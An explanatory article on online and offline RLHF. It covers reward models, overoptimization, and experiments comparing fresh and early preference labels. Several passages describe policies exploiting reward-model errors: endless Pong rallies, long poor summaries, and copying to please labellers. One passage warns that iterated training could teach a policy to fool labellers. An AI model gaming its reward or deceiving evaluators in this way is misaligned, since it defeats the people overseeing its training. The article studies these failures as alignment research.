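# Online and offline alignment of language models: fresh feedback, reward overoptimization and cost

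## Reward models, overoptimization and the meanings of "online"

Developers of large language models first train a model to predict text, then train it further towards human preferences. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and the training makes the kind of answers they prefer more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In offline alignment, developers train on a fixed set of judgements and do not sample from the model as it changes. In online alignment, they collect new answers, new judgements, or both during training.

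The two terms reflect a practical choice. A developer who can afford 100,000 comparisons may buy them all at the start, on answers from the current model. Or the developer may buy 25,000, train the model, buy the next 25,000 on answers from the improved model, and repeat until all 100,000 are bought. Both plans pay for the same number of judgements, but the second adds waiting time and extra training runs, so the question is what it gains. Developers do face this choice in practice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes contracts under which vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks.

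### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step pipeline that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers; OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts. The result is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the starting point from which researchers measure later drift. A policy is a model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$.

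The second step collects preference labels. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, and a labeller marks which is better. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and covered 33,000 prompts. To turn such verdicts into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

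The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other is preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher is preferred 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

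The formula is a simplification. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert points out that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else, and that people's preferences change with context and are sometimes circular. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices.

Nobody can ask a person to score every response during training, so developers train a reward model to do it. They take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place one that outputs a single number. Then they adjust the model's parameters $\phi$ to minimize this loss:

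$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled comparisons, $y_w$ the response that won, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the set. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the winner two points higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points lower. Training minimizes the loss, so it reduces confident mistakes like the second as far as it can.

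In the third step the policy, which begins as a copy of the reference model, writes responses to further prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability in small updates towards the responses with high scores. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

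where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and the first term is the average score of the policy's own responses (in this formula $D$ supplies only the prompts). The second term is a penalty on drift. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, over responses that the policy produces, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero while the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely have given. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. In practice developers subtract $\beta$ times the logarithm from each response's score, so a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses $2.3\beta$ points.

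Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. The pipeline works well enough that labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

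### Why a rising score can hide falling quality

The third step is the weak point, because no person looks at the responses while the policy changes. The reward model was trained on responses from the old policy, but it now scores responses from the new one. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of mismatch between training data and later use distribution shift.

Suppose, for example, that every response in the labelled set has between 20 and 100 words. In that range, longer answers usually contain more of what the reader needs, so labellers tend to prefer them, and the reward model learns to give about one point per fifty words. This rule works well for the answers it was trained on. But because longer answers score higher, training pushes the policy to write 200 words, then 600. The reward model gives the 200-word answer 4 points and the 600-word answer 12. Under the Bradley–Terry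 formula, that gap implies that more than 99.9% of readers would prefer the longer answer, when in fact readers give up at 250 words. The developer can't see this during training because the screen shows only the reward model's score, which keeps rising.

Length is a problem in real training runs too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses it as an illustration and reports that optimized policies sometimes wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better. Stiennon and colleagues tested a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on summaries that labellers had improved by shortening them. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When the team trained policies heavily against an earlier reward model, the summaries were long, poor and full of oddities.

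This is called overoptimization. Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but true quality rises only for a while and then often falls (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). The score is only a proxy for what people want. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy scores highly on new prompts too, but the scores no longer measure what the developer cares about.

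Mere noise in the reward model would not be enough to cause a fall, and this matters for what fresh feedback can fix. Write the proxy score as $X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality of a response with proxy score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] \;=\; s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

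where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads. If the error spreads as widely as true quality does, a response that scores 4 is really worth 2 on average. That is disappointing, but a response that scores 8 is still worth more than one that scores 4. Under this kind of error true quality climbs more slowly than the score and never turns down. In their experiments it did turn down, and they put this mainly on distribution shift: the policy had moved to places where the link between score and quality no longer held.

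In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a policy against a fixed proxy and measured throughout training how often the proxy picked the better of two responses from the current policy. The proxy's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data.

A developer can limit overoptimization by raising the KL penalty, but only up to a point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping the training early. It limited how far the policy moved from the reference model but did not improve true quality at a given distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. With a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues could eliminate overoptimization using the penalty alone, but only with a weight so large that performance suffered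 noticeably. A strong penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, so the policy misses any better answers that lie further out. Buying fresh labels in rounds lets the developer, in principle, train the reward model on the region the policy has just entered. In the invented example, a few hundred comparisons between 200-word and 600-word answers would be enough to correct the rule about length.

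### Three procedures under one name

Whether the gain is large has to be tested by experiment. The literature is needlessly hard to follow because researchers use "online" for at least three different procedures.

In one sense of "online", the policy keeps generating new responses during training, but a reward model fitted once on the old labels scores them all. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) both use the word for any method that needs samples from the policy during training. By this definition, the three-step pipeline above is online even if the developer buys every label at the start. The definition excludes methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on the labelled pairs.

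With **fresh labels in rounds**, the developer periodically collects new judgements on the current policy's responses, retrains the reward model and trains the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) call this iterated RLHF, the clearest name for it, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their second and third steps could be repeated like this, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

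**Continuous updating.** Here the rounds are so short that the reward model and the policy both change after every small batch of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, compares this with periodic retraining. Its "periodic" version gathers 400 batches of 64 choices, 25,600 in all, before training a new reward model and a new policy from the original starting points. Its "online" version adjusts both models a little after each batch of 64. According to the report, shorter periods help more, but each round requires another full retraining, which the small adjustments avoid.

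| Procedure | Responses | Preference labels | Reward model | Who judges the current policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully offline | Fixed | Fixed | None, or fitted once | Nobody |
| Fresh samples, frozen reward model | Fresh | Fixed | Fitted once | The reward model alone |
| Iterated RLHF | Fresh | Fresh, in large rounds | Retrained each round | People or an AI judge between policy runs; the reward model during them |
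| Continuous updating | Fresh | Fresh, in small batches | Adjusted after each batch | People or an AI judge on some responses; the reward model on the rest |

The same procedure can be called "online" in one paper and "offline" in another. What Asghari and colleagues call "offline RLHF" gathers all labels first, then trains the policy on its own new samples against a frozen reward model, which Tang and colleagues call online training. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, and called this the "offline setting" to distinguish it from an earlier project with a shorter cycle. Two years later, Gao and colleagues recommended an "online setup", by which they meant much the same thing, periodic retraining on fresh human labels. The related term "on-policy" is also used loosely. Strictly, it means data from the latest version of the policy, but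 Lambert notes that in work on preference data it often refers more broadly to data from the current family of models.

Theoretical work tends to study procedures between the second and third. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each iteration of online RLHF adds one new prompt with two responses from the current policy and refits the reward model to all the data gathered so far. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also refits after every observation. Refitting this often is convenient for proofs but would be prohibitively expensive with a large model.

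Some methods are hybrids, such as *AERO* (2026), in which the policy generates 20 candidate responses to each prompt. An outside judge provides true labels for some of the resulting pairs, and a group of reward models labels the rest. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the judge's labels so that they don't learn from their own predictions.

This distinction matters to a developer with a fixed budget, because evidence that fresh samples help is not evidence that fresh labels help. Tang and colleagues stress that the online and offline training they compare start from the same labelled comparisons. If online training performs better, it has made better use of the old labels, without any new information about what people want. A reward model that has learned a wrong rule about length still has it at the end. The result is a good argument for sampling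 from the policy during training, but it gives no reason to pay for a second round of labelling.

Conversely, because iterated RLHF uses fresh samples within every round, researchers who compare it with a purely offline method may credit the new labels for a gain that sampling alone would have produced. A fair test of the developer's question would keep the total number of labels equal, let the policy sample freely in both arms, and vary only whether the labels were collected all at once or in rounds.

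### A reward model in place of people

Such tests need many judgements. To draw one curve of true quality against drift, a researcher must measure quality at dozens of points in a run, with enough comparisons at each point to detect a small effect, and then repeat this for every setting. With paid labellers this soon becomes unaffordable, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies alone. They could score any policy with both the gold model and its proxy and see where the scores diverged. From these runs they also fitted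 a formula for how true quality changes with drift.

Most later measurements of overoptimization have copied this design. Tang and colleagues used a gold model of 11 billion parameters with policies and proxies of 770 million, and Wolf and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion with proxies of 70 and 160 million. The gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxy. As Coste and colleagues explain, human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the difference in size makes the gold model similarly hard for the proxy to capture.

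The simulated labeller's behaviour varies more between studies. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. Asghari and colleagues picked each winner at random, using the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the scores of a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

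The method is good for comparing training procedures under a stable judge, and it has produced results that would have been too expensive to obtain with human labels. But a gold reward model is more consistent than human annotators. It gives each response one score, so its preferences are never cyclic, and a proxy of the same form can in principle match them. Its judgments also don't change with fatigue or a new reading of the instructions. Flipping labels at random imitates human disagreement only roughly, because annotators share tastes and blind spots that make their errors systematic. The proxy and gold model are also both built from language models, often related ones, and Gao and colleagues list the likely correlation between them as a reason the results might not carry over to people. If the proxy shares the gold model's mistakes, the simulation will probably understate how far a real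 policy can go wrong.

The largest omission is labeller error. People sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and Gao and colleagues say that their setting leaves out this gap between what labellers mark and what people want. The omission is serious when labels are bought in rounds, because each new round corrects the reward model where it disagrees with the labellers, but not where the labellers themselves are fooled. A policy trained through many rounds could become steadily better at fooling them. In a simulation that policy would count as a success, because the gold model's score defines quality.

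## Experiments with people in the loop, 2017 to 2023

Researchers first compared fresh and early labels in video games. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta extended the method to text summaries and then to chat assistants. They also went from collecting labels continuously to collecting them in large batches and weekly rounds. Three of the five projects compared equal or nearly equal numbers of fresh and early labels, which a fair test requires. The other two, including by far the largest of the five, did not control for the number of labels.

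### Labels that arrive during training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play seven Atari games and to move simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the clip in which better things happened. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. The model's score for a clip was the sum of its scores for each moment in the clip. While the agent practised, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the software kept refitting the reward model to their answers. Each robot task took 700 human comparisons and each game took 5,500, which amounted to between half an hour and five hours of human time.

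The researchers collected these labels at an uneven rate. For the robots, they gathered a quarter of the labels at the start, from an untrained policy that moved at random. After two million steps, labels arrived at half the initial rate. The researchers wanted a usable reward model from the beginning but also needed to adapt it as the agent reached new situations. In the games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that old labels would not outweigh new ones.

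The team removed parts of the method one at a time to find out what each contributed. In one variant, they gathered every label at the beginning, so the reward model no longer changed as the agent continued to practise. A program with access to the true score replaced people in all these tests. It provided 700 labels for each robot task and between 5,000 and 5,500 for each game. The team averaged the results over several runs.

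The agents trained on early labels did badly. In Pong, some became good at not losing points but did not score any, and played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves indefinitely.

The authors attribute this to the agent meeting different situations as it improves. A reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximizes this part can behave bizarrely. This might happen in Pong, where a paddle that moves at random misses most balls and rarely scores. The early clips presumably contain many lost points and very few won ones, so a reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad but gets little evidence that scoring is good.

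This experiment comes close to a fair test, because the agent could practise freely in both arms and only the timing of the labels differed. It also rules out labeller error as the cause, since the simulated labeller made no mistakes. But it probably exaggerates the gain a language model developer should expect. An untrained game agent behaves at random, whereas a language model after supervised fine-tuning already writes passable answers, which are much more like the answers it will write later.

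The runs with real people did not include a condition with only early labels, though their results weakly suggest that timing matters for human labels too. In most games, human labels worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest that one reason for the weaker results may be that contractors labelled at an uneven pace, which left labels bunched in narrow parts of the game. In one robot task, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

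Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, made the comparison with a language model and paid labellers. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of the four tasks, it continued book excerpts, and labellers chose the happiest of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts, and labellers chose the best of four summaries.

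In the offline arm, all the labels concerned responses from the original model. In the online arm, labels continued to arrive during training on this schedule:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\Big(1 - \big(1 - n/N_\pi\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $l(n)$ is the number of labels the team needed before the policy generated its $n$th training response, $N_0$ is the number collected before training, $N$ is the total, and $N_\pi$ is the number of responses in the whole run, two million. By halfway through the run, the team needed to have collected three quarters of the remaining $N - N_0$ labels. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. The team trained the reward model once before the policy's first response and 19 more times during the run, each time afresh on all the labels collected so far. Setting $N_0 = N$ gives the offline arm.

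Fresh labels made little or no difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels in each arm, labellers preferred the online policy's continuations 50% of the time for happiness and 52% for description. Fresh labels did seem to help with summaries. With 60,000 labels in each arm, labellers preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.) The paper also reports that the offline policy's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate.

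They suggest that the tasks differ because style needs very little data. Earlier research had shown that language models can learn to recognize sentiment from a handful of labels, and in their own tests 20,000 offline labels were hardly better than 5,000. Another reason may be that a rule such as "cheerful words are good" stays true as the policy writes more cheerfully, so a reward model fitted to the old continuations can still rank the new ones. A summary can be wrong in many more ways, and training may lead the policy into errors that the original model seldom made.

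The 64% is suggestive but not conclusive, because each arm had only one training run and the gap may partly reflect luck. In the same table, an online policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of Reddit comparisons against one trained on 30,000, although extra labels should not make a policy worse. The choice of posts is a smaller source of error, about three percentage points either way, since labellers compared summaries of 1,024 posts, with a majority vote of three on each. ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, favoured the online policy by three points on the news articles and hardly at all on Reddit. According to the paper, the three points may be largely noise.

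The online policies became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries were true to the post, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But they were worried that labellers preferred the online policy's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, and suspected that labellers were looking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The same workforce supplied the training labels and judged the final comparison. The 64% therefore shows that fresh labels brought the policy closer to these labellers' habits, which does not necessarily mean the summaries were better.

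### The move to batches

Although online collection had produced their best summaries, Ziegler and colleagues decided against using it again. Their system had to gather labels, retrain the reward model and train the policy at the same time, and a bug in any of these processes broke the whole run. They also found it hard to change one part and see the effect. They often switched to offline training to find and fix a bug, then switched back.

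Quality control suffered most. The labelling company, Scale AI, had to return answers quickly, so the reward model might already have trained on a careless worker's labels by the time the company identified that worker. Scale AI tested its workers by mixing in questions for which trusted labellers had agreed on the answer. At first nobody could tell these from the real questions, because both showed responses from the original model, but the real questions began to look different as the policy changed. In an earlier version of the project, labellers gave each response a mark from 1 to 10, and their marks drifted during training as they got used to the new responses.

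These problems also affect the comparison between online and offline labels. The team expected online collection to be crucial, so it gathered even the offline labels under the same time pressure. An offline dataset with slower, more careful checking might have done better.

They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, as in iterated RLHF. This gives the labelling company much more time to check each batch, and engineers can work on one stage at a time. They cited earlier dialogue research in which batched and online training performed about equally well in simulation.

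In OpenAI's next summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 labels, each time using all the labels collected so far. The labels for the first generation compared summaries from an early supervised model with one another and with human-written ones. Later batches added summaries from newer supervised models and from policies trained with reinforcement learning, as well as summaries that the previous reward model had picked as the best of up to 512 samples.

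In nearly half of the comparisons in the last batch, both summaries came from a single policy trained against the third-generation reward model. The team had good reason to want labels for this policy, because the heavily optimized policies that wrote long, poor summaries had been trained against the same reward model. For the most extreme of those policies, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

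It is hard to say how much the last batch helped. The researchers had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose what seemed best at the time. They also cleaned the data and improved the training settings between generations. They list no reward model trained on 65,000 labels from the starting model alone, so there is no baseline for measuring the gain from fresh labels.

The labels were much better. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Working in batches probably helped by allowing time for checks, but the team also trained its labellers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers' standards might have shifted over such a long project, so the researchers included some comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones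 in most batches. Each side's share of wins stayed constant apart from noise.

### Weekly rounds for chat assistants

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used iterated RLHF on a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with it and chose between two replies at each turn.

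The researchers collected labels in rounds because the reward model was weak at high scores. A reward model is well calibrated if people's choices match the probabilities that its scores imply. Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated over the whole range of replies. But they were less accurate on pairs in which both replies had high scores, and accuracy fell further as the minimum score was raised. The researchers give three reasons: excellent replies are harder to tell apart, the dataset contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. New labels can directly fix only the shortage of excellent replies.

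In a second experiment, the researchers split their labels in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. This check needs no new labels, but it misses any error that both reward models share.

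They addressed this with iterated RLHF, because a policy that scores highly should produce the kind of replies that the dataset lacked. They ran a round roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each round they trained new models on the old and new comparisons together, so only the data carried over from one round to the next. They relied very little on the KL penalty, which took less than a tenth of a point off the reward with $\beta = 0.001$ and a divergence that usually stayed below 100.

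Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies less varied, so labels on a single policy might cover only a narrow range of replies. The team therefore gave crowdworkers several snapshots at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different rounds. This also let the researchers compare the snapshots.

By the end they had three sets of helpfulness comparisons. The base set had 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model. Another 52,000 came from rejection sampling, in which the starting model wrote several replies, most often 16, and an early reward model picked the best one to show. The last 22,000 came from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on all three sets to one trained on the "static" dataset, which left out the weekly labels. But according to the paper, the first assistant also had about 20% more data and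 better training settings, such as a reward model that could take in conversations twice as long.

They therefore ran a controlled test. They used identical settings to train one policy on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each set. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

This experiment provides the best evidence from these years that the source of the labels matters for a chat assistant judged by real people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which involves no training of the policy, and a developer could collect such data in a single extra round. The two policies were also trained on partly different prompts, because each used the prompts from its own set of comparisons. Finally, Bai and colleagues think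 the crowdworkers' quality probably improved during the project, which would make the later labels better whatever policy they concerned.

Even with fresh labels, the reward model was not fully reliable. When crowdworkers compared snapshots from the final training run, the policy had improved considerably less than the reward model's scores implied. Much of the gap arose because the researchers had computed those scores on stored conversations, which differed from those crowdworkers later had with the assistant.

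Meta collected labels on a far larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches, and five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. To keep the reward model accurate, Meta collected preferences on responses from the latest models before each new round of training.

Annotators could mark a preference as anything from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure", and the share of near-ties rose dramatically over the batches as the policies improved. The final reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the clearest pairs but on only 54.7% of the near-ties, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's final reward model showed a similar pattern, with 74% accuracy on held-out base comparisons and 67% on those from the weekly policies. A fresh label concerns the responses that matter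 most at that stage, but it may well carry less information than an early one.

At Meta, each policy up to RLHF-V3 learned only from the best responses of the version before it, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The team then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures.

To check for overoptimization, the researchers scored their policies with a second reward model trained on public preference data. Its scores did not diverge from those of the reward model used in training. The researchers hypothesize that repeatedly updating the reward model may have helped, but they also used a KL penalty and stopped training early based on results on held-out prompts. They did not train a policy for equally long against a frozen reward model, so the results don't show which precaution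 mattered.

The progress from V1 to V5 has the same limitation. Later versions were trained with more labels, harder prompts and longer conversations, and the training method also changed after V4. Reward-model accuracy was still rising with the number of labels, so more data alone would have brought some improvement. Touvron and colleagues also kept public comparisons of other models' responses in their training data because they saw no sign of harm. Old labels may therefore still be useful alongside fresh ones, even if they are not enough by themselves.

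### How far the comparisons reach

In the three comparisons with equal or nearly equal numbers of labels, early labels did as well as fresh ones for simple matters of style, but worse in games, summaries and conversation. Extra data can't explain these results, so they are more convincing than the steady improvement in Meta's much larger project. Labels on a starting model's responses probably go out of date as training proceeds, at least for harder tasks.

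The size of the effect is much less certain. Each comparison with human labellers seems to use only one training run per arm, and the GPT-2 results suggest that chance can change a win rate by ten points. The early-labels arm was also a weak baseline, since all its labels were for responses from the starting model. A developer can buy a better fixed dataset, for example one that includes responses from several stronger models or the best of many samples. None of these projects compared fresh labels with a fixed dataset of that kind.

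The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the number of rounds, because no team varied it while keeping the total number of labels fixed. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model 20 times in a run, Anthropic updated its models for about five weeks, and OpenAI's later summarization project went through four generations. If the second round brings most of the benefit, a developer could stop there and avoid most of the trouble of online collection. Researchers later studied repeated rounds using gold reward models in place of people.

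## How much each round of retraining helps: a 2022 formula and a 2025 test

In 2022, Gao and colleagues derived a formula for how much each additional round of retraining should add. They based it on the shape of a curve they had measured within a single round, in which true quality rises and then falls. In 2025, Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds in simulation.

### The curve for a single round

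In the gold-model simulation described earlier, Gao and colleagues used PPO to train policies of 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies, without a KL penalty. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's responses average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A trained policy that scores 2 therefore gives responses that are, on average, two standard deviations better than the starting policy's.

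They measured drift as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$. The square root is convenient because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. In their runs it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew at a roughly steady pace. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The logarithm is natural, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the team fitted to the data. At $d = 1$ the logarithm is zero, so the score is $\alpha$. The average gain per unit of distance, $R/d$, falls by $0.69\beta$ every time $d$ doubles. It eventually turns negative, which means the policy is worse than the one it started from.

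Gao and colleagues link the constants to different errors in the reward model. Independent noise, which only slows the rise in true quality, affects $\alpha$. If the proxy score rises by 1.5 per unit of distance and $\alpha$ is 1, a third of the apparent progress comes from picking responses that the reward model happens to overrate. The constant $\beta$ mostly reflects distribution shift, which bends the curve down.

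The fits partly support this reading. The value of $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which makes sense if larger reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses. But when a reader of their online summary doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that some of the noise can be separated and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

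The curve itself is better supported, though the team tested it less severely than a related law for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. They chose that law, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning law only after seeing the data, and checked that a fit to the early part of a curve extrapolated to the later part. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning law also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

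### From one round to several

Now suppose a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$. After each round the developer collects fresh labels on the current policy's responses, trains a new reward model and continues from the same policy. If every round follows the curve above, it adds

$$\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big)$$

to the gold score. Multiplying by $k$ gives the total, and since $\log(d/k) = \log d - \log k$,

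$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The gain over one long round of the same total distance is $\beta d \log k$. It arises because the curve is steepest at the start, while the reward model is still scoring responses like those in its training data, and each new reward model returns the policy to that steep part.

Gao and colleagues state two assumptions behind this sum. The first is that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. This is a strong assumption because later labels compare better responses, which are harder to tell apart. The reward models used in Anthropic's weekly rounds, for example, were less accurate on pairs of good replies. The second is that distances add up, so that $k$ rounds of length $d/k$ leave the policy at distance $d$ from the start. They based this on how $d$ grows steadily within a run, but a new reward model may push the policy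 in a new direction or partly back the way it came. In ordinary geometry, four steps of 2.5 at right angles to one another end at a distance of 5 from the start, not 10.

The gain depends on $\beta$ but not $\alpha$, so under this formula extra rounds repair only the errors due to distribution shift. Retraining may well correct the particular responses that the old reward model overrated by chance, but the new reward model makes chance errors about as large, and the next round of training selects for those.

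However, this conclusion partly restates the assumption that $\alpha$ is constant, which means that no reward model is less noisy than the one before. A developer who trains each reward model on all the labels collected so far would expect some of the noise to average out.

### An example with invented coefficients

Let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. In a single round, the score peaks where the slope of the curve, $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, is zero. The peak score is 1.79, at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$. By $d = 10$ the score has fallen to 0.79, and past $d \approx 12.2$ the policy is worse than it was at the start.

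If the developer covers the same distance of 10 in four rounds of 2.5, each round ends well before the score would peak and adds 1.58. The final score is 6.33, eight times the score from a single round of 10.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Score at $d = 10$ | Score at $d = 10$ with $\log(1+d)$ in place of $\log d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.56 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.33 | 4.99 |
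| 8 | 1.25 | 9.11 | 6.76 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 11.88 | 8.06 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 14.65 | 8.91 |

At a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, here $0.4 \times 10 \times \log 2 = 2.77$. Each additional round adds less than the one before: the second adds 2.77, the third 1.62 and the fourth 1.15. A developer who pays the same price for each round would therefore eventually stop. But the formula can't be right that the total never levels off.

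The problem is the fitted curve, which has an infinite slope at $d = 0$. Gao and colleagues knew this and tried a version with $\log(1+d)$, whose slope at the start is $\alpha$, but it extrapolated much worse to long distances, so they kept the original. The choice makes little practical difference for one long round, but with many short rounds, all of the training happens on the part of the curve that they trusted least. The last column of the table applies the rejected version to the same invented coefficients. With it, the score can't exceed $\alpha d$, which is 10. The team warned that their result could hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, but didn't estimate that number.

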